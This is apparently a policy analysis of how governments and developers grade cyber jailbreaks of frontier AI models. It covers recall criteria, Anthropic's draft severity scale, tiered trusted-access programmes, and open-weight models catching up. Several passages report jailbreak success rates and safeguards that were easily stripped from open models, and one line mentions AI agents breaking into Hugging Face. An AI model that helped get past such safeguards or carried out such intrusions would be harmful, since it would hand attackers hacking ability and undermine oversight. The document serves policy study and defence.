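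One possible test for a recall is how much a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic counts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported in June as minor because they stayed within the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unlock one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them. By this test, a universal jailbreak would be the natural trigger for a recall.

The government does not seem to have applied that test to other companies. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours of starting. GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview in the Institute's hacking tests, yet it stayed on general sale. The cases are not identical, because when official testers report a jailbreak, the developer can fix it before anyone else finds it. But an administration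 official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, whether a safeguard failure matters depends on how strong the model is, and the government had not published a measure of that strength.

A second difficulty is that a successful jailbreak may not produce anything harmful. Riegler and colleagues used a group of small models to launch 225 attacks each on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks were meant to elicit instructions for explosives, a phishing email and help breaking into a computer. An AI judge scored how far each model had complied, and one of the researchers read every answer the judge counted as a success.

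| Target | Attacks the AI judge counted as successful | Attacks that a human reader found to yield usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |

The judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. One person made all the human judgements in a single pass, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Two automated graders that used a stricter published method put Claude at 4.9 and 11.6 per cent, and GPT-4o at more than 40 per cent. A regulator who pulled models from sale because of a raw jailbreak rate could therefore punish a model for refusals that a judge misread as compliance.

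Restriction can also be partial. CNAS lists responses ranging from fixing the single jailbreak, to wider safeguard changes and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. If attackers might already have the unlocked ability, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Officials need a way to grade the failure so they can choose among these responses.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

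In early July Anthropic published a draft of such a grading system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. A jailbreak receives a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
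- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published one gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to develop, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

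Capability gain measures how much hacking skill a jailbreak provides, while ease of weaponisation measures how little skill with AI models someone needs to use it. A jailbreak that took days of patient prompting but produced an exploit most professionals could not write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

The scorer begins with capability gain. If G, B, W and D are the four scores in the order above, the procedure is:

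If G = 0, the level is 0 and scoring stops.

If G > 0, the sum G + B + W + D determines a provisional level.

Final level ≥ provisional level.

The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the factor were four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

Reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the model had revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with others. This discretion lets them correct for cases where adding scores rates a dangerous jailbreak too low. For example, if the axes carry similar weight, a public and easy technique that gives attackers a little help with many tasks can outscore a secret one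 that produces a single devastating exploit.

By Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain, which would limit it to level 0 however easy the technique was to use. The scale was drafted weeks after the dispute, and it would favor Anthropic by classifying the finding that caused the dispute as informational. The limit is still reasonable, since recalling one model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from another.

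### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It let attackers run code on other people's servers through Log4j, a component that a vast number of programs use to record events.

If a jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool or model could find it, the capability gain would be high because the attacker would learn of a way into many servers that nobody was defending. The scorer would then score the other axes and give the jailbreak a serious rating.

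If the same jailbreak drew the same answer from the same model in 2026, the capability gain and the level would both be zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The level differs between the two cases because the other available tools have changed, even though the model behaves identically.

A severity level therefore needs a date. It also measures how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, not how dangerous the flaw is. Some neglected server may still run a vulnerable copy of Log4j, and an attacker who breaks into it can do as much damage as in 2021, but no longer needs a jailbroken model to find the way in.

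The answer also depends on whether the model only finds the flaw or also writes an exploit for it. Finding a flaw that is already public gives attackers nothing new, but most of them may still be unable to write a reliable exploit for it. A scorer who looked only at the finding would record zero and miss the help the exploit provides. In the Amazon case, Anthropic sensibly tested other models on both tasks.

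### Who chooses the baseline

The result of the first step, and sometimes of the whole procedure, depends on which tools the scorer compares the jailbreak with. According to Riegler and colleagues, the draft allows a score of zero only if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra help from an expert. A developer could not, for instance, justify a zero by pointing to a weaker model that found a flaw only after a specialist had told it where to look. But someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable time or an equivalent harness, and in June Anthropic chose the models and ran the comparison itself.

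Including rival models in the baseline also lets one developer's weak safeguards lower the measured severity of other developers' failures. If anybody can obtain a certain kind of exploit from one company's strong but poorly protected model, a jailbreak that extracts the same exploit from a better-protected competitor scores zero. That score is appropriate when an official is deciding whether to recall the competitor's model, since attackers could still get the exploit from the first model. It is a poor measure of whether the industry's safeguards are good enough, because the exploit might become unavailable if both companies tightened theirs. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by leaving rival models out of the baseline, but it therefore ignores a source that attackers have.

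CNAS would make the government responsible for the baseline. Under its proposal, which predates Anthropic's draft, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. They would consider how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could obtain the technique. The CJS scale has counterparts to all three criteria. The agencies would also consider whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Any scheme for grading hacking jailbreaks should include this last criterion, because a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task can support a whole attack.

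Government scoring would have helped in June, because the department that imposed the controls employed testers who could have checked Amazon's report before it acted. But it would not remove every conflict of interest, since the government was a party to the dispute.

### Whether a developer can grade itself

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers, think developers have reasons to grade their own failures too leniently. They write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attack, and that a record of known risks could help someone who later sued them. In their experience, developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and set their own deadlines for repairs.

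The rule against lowering a level gives only limited protection. It stops a manager from overriding an inconvenient total, but a lenient scorer can still keep the total low by giving low marks on the axes, and a zero for capability gain decides the result by itself. Publishing the scale helps more, because outsiders who can learn the details of a jailbreak can grade it themselves and compare results.

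Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want researchers to be able to appeal grades to an independent expert, and developers to publish how often they overrule that expert. In the longer term, they propose an outside clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. The software industry has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. A clearing house would also be well placed to count jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which no single developer has an incentive to do.

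Anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other developers whose models are affected, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports, and its programme for jailbreaks concerning biological and other weapons requires much stricter secrecy. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

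### Adoption

No government or rival developer appears to have publicly adopted the CJS scale. Anthropic called it an early draft and asked for criticism. The involvement of Amazon, Microsoft and Google gives the scale a better chance of adoption than if Anthropic had developed it alone, and Amazon's involvement is notable because its researchers' report started the dispute. But helping to draft the scale does not commit a company to accept its grades, and Riegler and colleagues considered it undecided whether the scale would become a shared standard.

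0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an alternative to the CJS scale, a public score from 0 to 10 that rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects, the range of subjects it works on and the danger of the output. The two systems can rank the same technique quite differently. A technique that works on every major model would do well on 0DIN's first criterion, but a CJS scorer would give it nothing if the attacker could get the same results from an ordinary tool. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding which weakness the industry should fix first, and the CJS scale for deciding whether a particular model has become more dangerous than the alternatives.

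The scale can prevent a repeat of the June export controls only if the government agrees in advance how it will respond to each level. Anthropic has said it will begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Lutnick did not promise to leave a model on sale if a jailbreak scored low.

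## Lines drawn by who the user is

On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the public off Fable 5, which restricted access by customer rather than by model. OpenAI began restricting GPT-5.6 by customer the same day. A filter that checks only the text of a request cannot distinguish a bank's security staff from a thief, but a developer that knows who is asking can help the staff and refuse the thief.

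Developers have based access on who the user is in two ways. In a preview, selected customers get a new model early and everyone else gets it later. In a trusted-access programme, verified defenders get answers that the public does not get at all.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government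 had tested and approved it. Altman told employees in a memo that the limited release was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on Friday 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected to need government approval for each customer or to start with so few, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

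Accounts differ on what approval involved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear customers first, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI left out anyone officials objected to, but neither gives the criteria for approval or mentions an organisation that officials rejected.

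The approved companies got the models early, but with safeguards on. OpenAI warned them that its filters might block or delay legitimate work, and said it wanted to learn, before the wider release, how often this happened.

Meanwhile CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Late on 7 July OpenAI announced the general release of GPT-5.6, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

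Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official is right about the executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the denial is less convincing as an account of what happened, because OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The general release came at about the time Altman had hoped, so officials do not seem to have held the model back longer than OpenAI expected once it had agreed to the preview.

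### Two everyday models in the same preview

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and OpenAI held back all of them during the preview. Sol is the most powerful. OpenAI describes Terra as a model for everyday work that performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna as its fast, low-cost model.

The government's stated reason fits Sol best. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the parts of an exploit, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own.

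The reason is harder to apply to Terra. GPT-5.5 was on public sale from April and throughout the preview, even though it had roughly matched Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests. If Terra was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, holding Terra back did not keep any new ability from attackers. If that level of ability was too dangerous for the public, officials should have worried about GPT-5.5 as well.

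There may have been better reasons for including the smaller models. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.5 was about general performance, and Terra may have been better at hacking than its general scores suggest. All three models did much better on ExploitGym when they had more time to reason. A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, and the safeguards were new for the whole family. But neither OpenAI nor the government published a separate case for restricting Terra or Luna.

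In practice, the restriction covered a new product family, regardless of the work each model was meant for. Ordinary users were little affected, since they could keep using GPT-5.5 and waited 13 days for a cheaper equivalent. A longer preview would have affected them more. Politico reports that the August framework exempts lower-cost models. If so, a similar preview today would probably leave out Luna and perhaps Terra.

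### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026. In April it began expanding the programme from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Members verified at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model with fewer restrictions on security work.

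OpenAI trained the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool to check for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to run it against a live address, and confirmed that the program worked by breaking into a vulnerable local test service.

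In August OpenAI reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with two levels. Daybreak Blue gives members GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen security requests, although OpenAI warns that some requests may still be blocked. Members need separate approval for Daybreak Red, which adds GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login:

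| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's training leads it to refuse them anyway. OpenAI had to train a different version of the model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get more of them answered. Mythos 5, by contrast, has the same weights as its public counterpart. The figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure willingness to answer, not skill.

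OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some specialised tasks, with mixed results. According to OpenAI's announcement, Sol did better at finding flaws and writing them up, and on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* omitted these two exceptions when it reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the company's other models at every task. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for hacking, the same as Sol.

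### Anthropic's trusted-access programme

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, Project Glasswing, which had about 50 members in April and about 200 after its June expansion. It chose members based on how much harm an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, but not access to Mythos.

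On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Every tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the tiers differ in what members may ask the models to do. Glasswing members move into the highest tier.

The next table compares OpenAI's two levels with Anthropic's three.

| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
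|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security and a legal declaration | Most defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | The same checks, plus separate approval | Exploit testing and advanced vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo identification or business registration, and secure logins | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws |
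| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations only, with up to 75 users each | Proof of security testing work, background checks and controlled devices | Penetration tests and exploit writing |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations only, with up to 25 users each | In-depth review with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the evidence each applicant needs. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with recognised certificates, and supplies a recent contract, report or client reference. For some requirements, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic accepts the organisation's own declaration. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion,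 election interference and mass destruction of data. Someone who only reviews code or fixes known flaws does not need to join.

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that the public model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The Defense tier's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team tier's safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same number as without safeguards. The largest increase in attacking power therefore comes between Defense and Red Team, which is also where Anthropic stops admitting individuals.

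Both companies can withdraw access. Anthropic may narrow or end a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI also monitors members' use, but a member can lose access without doing anything wrong. According to its help page, OpenAI removed individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected by a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and invited their owners to apply again with no guarantee of approval. A person who fails OpenAI's verification cannot retry or appeal, and support staff cannot explain or overturn the result. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days.

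### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should decide who may use which systems. Their principle is that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more dangerous if something goes wrong. They define three tiers:

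1. AI for Learning has deliberately limited ability and is open to everyone, including anonymous users.
2. AI for Exploration serves researchers, developers and businesses, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises.
3. Full-Scale Frontier AI is available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with complete records of use.

An assessor rates a system on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety (S). Each rating points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest of the four:

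T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Within the tiers, the breadth of access X runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously). It may not exceed a limit B that the regulator sets from the same four ratings. There is also an upper limit on capability:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

C ≤ C_max

Under Toh and Jain's proposal, a developer should not build or deploy a system above C_max for any user, however well vetted. They take this limit from a separate proposal about the point at which people lose effective control of AI, and do not give it a number. The companies' programmes have no equivalent, though OpenAI's Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development.

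The rule of taking the highest rating would put many everyday products in the top tier. Autonomy has five levels, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. Level 3, working for extended periods with authority to take outside actions, already pushes a system towards Tier 3. Suppose a coding assistant belongs in Tier 2 for capability and consequences, but its developer sells it to work unattended for hours. Its autonomy and intended use would then both point to Tier 3:

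T = max{2, 3, 2, 3} = 3

Only vetted organisations could use it, although many programmers now use such assistants for ordinary work. Fable 5 would probably also be in Tier 3, because it has the same capability as Mythos 5. Better safeguards could widen access within the tier but could not move the model to a lower one.

The combined measure S also merges two factors that should be measured separately. A more consequential use should raise the tier and narrow access, while better safety should widen it. Toh and Jain acknowledge larger problems, including that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands and depends on institutions and tests that are still immature. The scheme's main advantage over the current programmes is that the body granting access would not be selling it.

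### Who chooses the defenders

When AI developers decide who gets the best security tools, they also influence which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It added that selective access lets the developers make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both companies were considering going public.

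Officials have also had a say in who gets access. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics object that this amounts to informal licensing, without published criteria or a way to appeal.

The companies can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access while it is limited, and that they have since made the choice more predictable. In April an outsider could not have known how to join Glasswing, but a testing firm can now read Anthropic's list and see which requirements it doesn't meet. The companies also have a commercial reason to widen access, because every new member is a paying customer, though this incentive is weaker for volunteers and poor institutions.

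Anthropic still keeps a lot of discretion. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considers whether a government could force a member to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable, but applicants cannot tell in advance how Anthropic will weigh them. An independent appeal would help most at OpenAI, where refusals are final even if they are mistaken.

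### Small organisations, volunteers and allies

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic treated small defenders very differently. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wide programme with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose members by the number of people an attack could affect. This makes sense for a scarce resource, but it favours large companies, which already have the best security teams, over a town's water supplier or a volunteer who maintains a small but important program.

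Anthropic accepted much of this criticism in June, when it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Its later expansions address several of the gaps:

- Regional hospitals, municipal utilities and individual researchers can apply for the Defense tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in usage credits for groups that secure open-source software.
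- In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and sending engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure.

Security vendors can also pass the benefits of these models on to their customers. OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build its models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic allows approved firms to use its models on customers' behalf if the customers receive only finished work and never prompt the model themselves. A hospital with no security staff may gain more from such a service than from direct access, although the arrangement strengthens the vendors that the developers have already chosen.

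Foreign defenders have had less certain access. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later, American export controls cut off every foreign user. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad, but a foreign electricity company that wants the highest tier still needs a review involving American officials.

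Excluding defenders can do the most harm during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models to investigate, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. He thought Daybreak Blue closed this gap, but it does so only for defenders who have already joined, because even a two-day wait is too long for someone under attack.

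Access to a stronger model also doesn't ensure that flaws get fixed. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported, based on a survey of some Glasswing partners, that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Todd cites a separate count of Anthropic's own findings by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public disclosure list, and 202 of those were marked as fixed. That is 0.8 per cent of all the findings and 7.4 per cent of those on the list. The second figure is a fairer measure of how quickly maintainers respond. A small organisation may need help with repairs more than it needs a stronger model to find further flaws.

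### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A thief who takes over a verified account gets whatever its owner could get. The risk grows with the number of members, so each expansion that makes access fairer also gives thieves more targets. Suppose all 200 or so Glasswing members filled their 25 places in the highest tier, and each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of their account in a year. The chance is invented, but the expected number of stolen accounts would be:

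200 × 25 × 0.001 = 5 a year

Both companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. Since 1 September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so tricking someone into revealing a password is not enough to get in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* approved of the stronger security but noted that the requirement prevents customers from fully automating some of their work. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will extend this to the Defense tier on 15 December. It also requires most members to let it keep records of their use so it can look for misuse.

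The tiers also limit the damage a thief could do with a stolen account. By Anthropic's test, a Defense account would be of little use for a long attack, but a Red Team account would give the thief the model's full ability until Anthropic noticed.

Secure logins do not stop a member who is dishonest or who attacks the wrong system by mistake. Verification establishes who a user is, but the model usually cannot check whether a computer's owner has agreed to a test. In OpenAI's React example, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the address it was given, although the request did not identify the owner. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it still relies on the teams' word.

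Checking who the user is also doesn't control what the model does by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with fewer safeguards carries risks from its own misbehaviour as well as from misuse. It advises Daybreak members to run the models in isolated environments, specify which systems they may access, and use a second automated check before any action that needs special permission.

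## Open-weight models and a baseline that keeps moving

Identity checks protect only models that stay on a developer's servers. If an attacker can download a free model with the same hacking ability, refusing them an account achieves nothing. The argument for lifting restrictions once that happens has three steps:

1. A restriction takes something useful away from legitimate users.
2. It protects the public only if it denies attackers an ability they cannot get elsewhere.
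3. Once they can get it elsewhere, the restriction keeps its cost and loses its benefit.

Restricting a model can still be worth something after a similar model appears elsewhere, if that model is weaker, more expensive or riskier to use. A rival developer's closed model serves a criminal poorly, because the developer keeps records and can close the account. A downloaded open-weight model has neither drawback, but the criminal needs the hardware to run it and the skill to set it up.

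### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is a set level of ability, and a relative threshold is a set lead over whatever is already available. If A is a model's hacking ability, the two rules are:

Fixed: restrict if A ≥ F

Relative: restrict if A − B(t) > M

F is the level the regulator has chosen, B(t) is the greatest ability attackers can get elsewhere on date t, and M is the lead the regulator will tolerate. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings and Anthropic's Mythos-class are fixed thresholds. Google DeepMind's uplift threshold is relative, as is the "state-of-the-art" wording that Axios' sources attributed to the August framework.

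Take Claude Mythos Preview, and suppose that F is its own level at writing exploits and M is zero.

| Date | What an attacker can download | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Models much weaker at exploits | Restricted | Restricted |
| 7 April 2027 | GLM-5.3, or something better | Restricted | Not restricted |

The 2027 row doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress. In September, Anthropic judged GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to be about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. If Anthropic is right, the relative rule would already lift the restriction on Mythos Preview, while the fixed rule would keep it in place indefinitely.

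A fixed threshold covers more models every year, until it includes the ones people use for ordinary programming. A relative threshold avoids this but can let danger grow in small steps. Suppose the margin M is 5 points on some test, the best available model scores 50, and each new release beats the last by 5. After eight releases the best model scores 90, and the rule has never restricted a model.

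### How far behind the open models are

AISI measures the gap by comparing an open model's release date with that of a closed model that scored about the same. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On the simulated corporate attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

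CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It likened the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

AISI warned that these results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 failed to complete an exploit in July, which suggested that open models would not repeat the jump, although its overall ExploitBench score was higher than GLM-5.2's, at 32 per cent compared with 24 per cent.

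Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If that is true, blocking exploit requests to American models will not stop Chinese developers from building models with hacking skill, because they can train that skill without copying American models.

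Six weeks later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted that the ability would spread. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, a ranking that excludes closed models.

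GLM-5.3 seems further behind in long attacks. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in Irregular's tests, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. The best current estimate is therefore a gap of about five months in writing exploits and probably a longer one in carrying out whole attacks.

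An open model is also more useful to an attacker than the gap in ability suggests, because its safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at a few thousand dollars of computing.

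### The falling price of a given ability

Attackers can also afford more as prices fall. In September Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, much faster than Epoch's average.

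Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of 10 to 1,000 times a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found falls of 24.5 times on one mathematics test and 3.23 times on a second.

None of these figures measures hacking, but they give a sense of scale. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in the spring of 2026. If hacking followed Epoch's average, the price of the same search after t years would be:

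20,000 ÷ 13ᵗ dollars

The cost would be about $5,500 after six months and $1,500 after a year. By the end of a year-long restriction, the ability would be more widespread and much cheaper.

Open models are already cheaper to use for hacking tasks, according to AISI's prices. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attempt at the whole corporate attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Opus model, but DeepSeek got less far than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

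A consumer graphics card is enough to run a fairly capable open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on one were at most a year behind the frontier. The comparison used general tests, but such small models may struggle more with long hacking tasks.

### Whether ordinary coding models have caught up with Mythos Preview

Ordinary models have caught up with the April 2026 Mythos Preview at attacking weakly defended networks. By August, the best publicly released models completed UK AISI's simulated corporate attack at least twice as often as Mythos Preview had in April. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that completing the simulation was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

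Whether other models have caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits depends on the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench and that GPT-6 Astra later reached the maximum score. Claude Opus 5 had a 52.4 per cent success rate on Firefox exploits, compared with the 72 per cent reported for Mythos Preview, so it had not caught up if the two tests were alike. The newer Opus 5.5 has overtaken even Mythos 5.1 on long attack scenarios.

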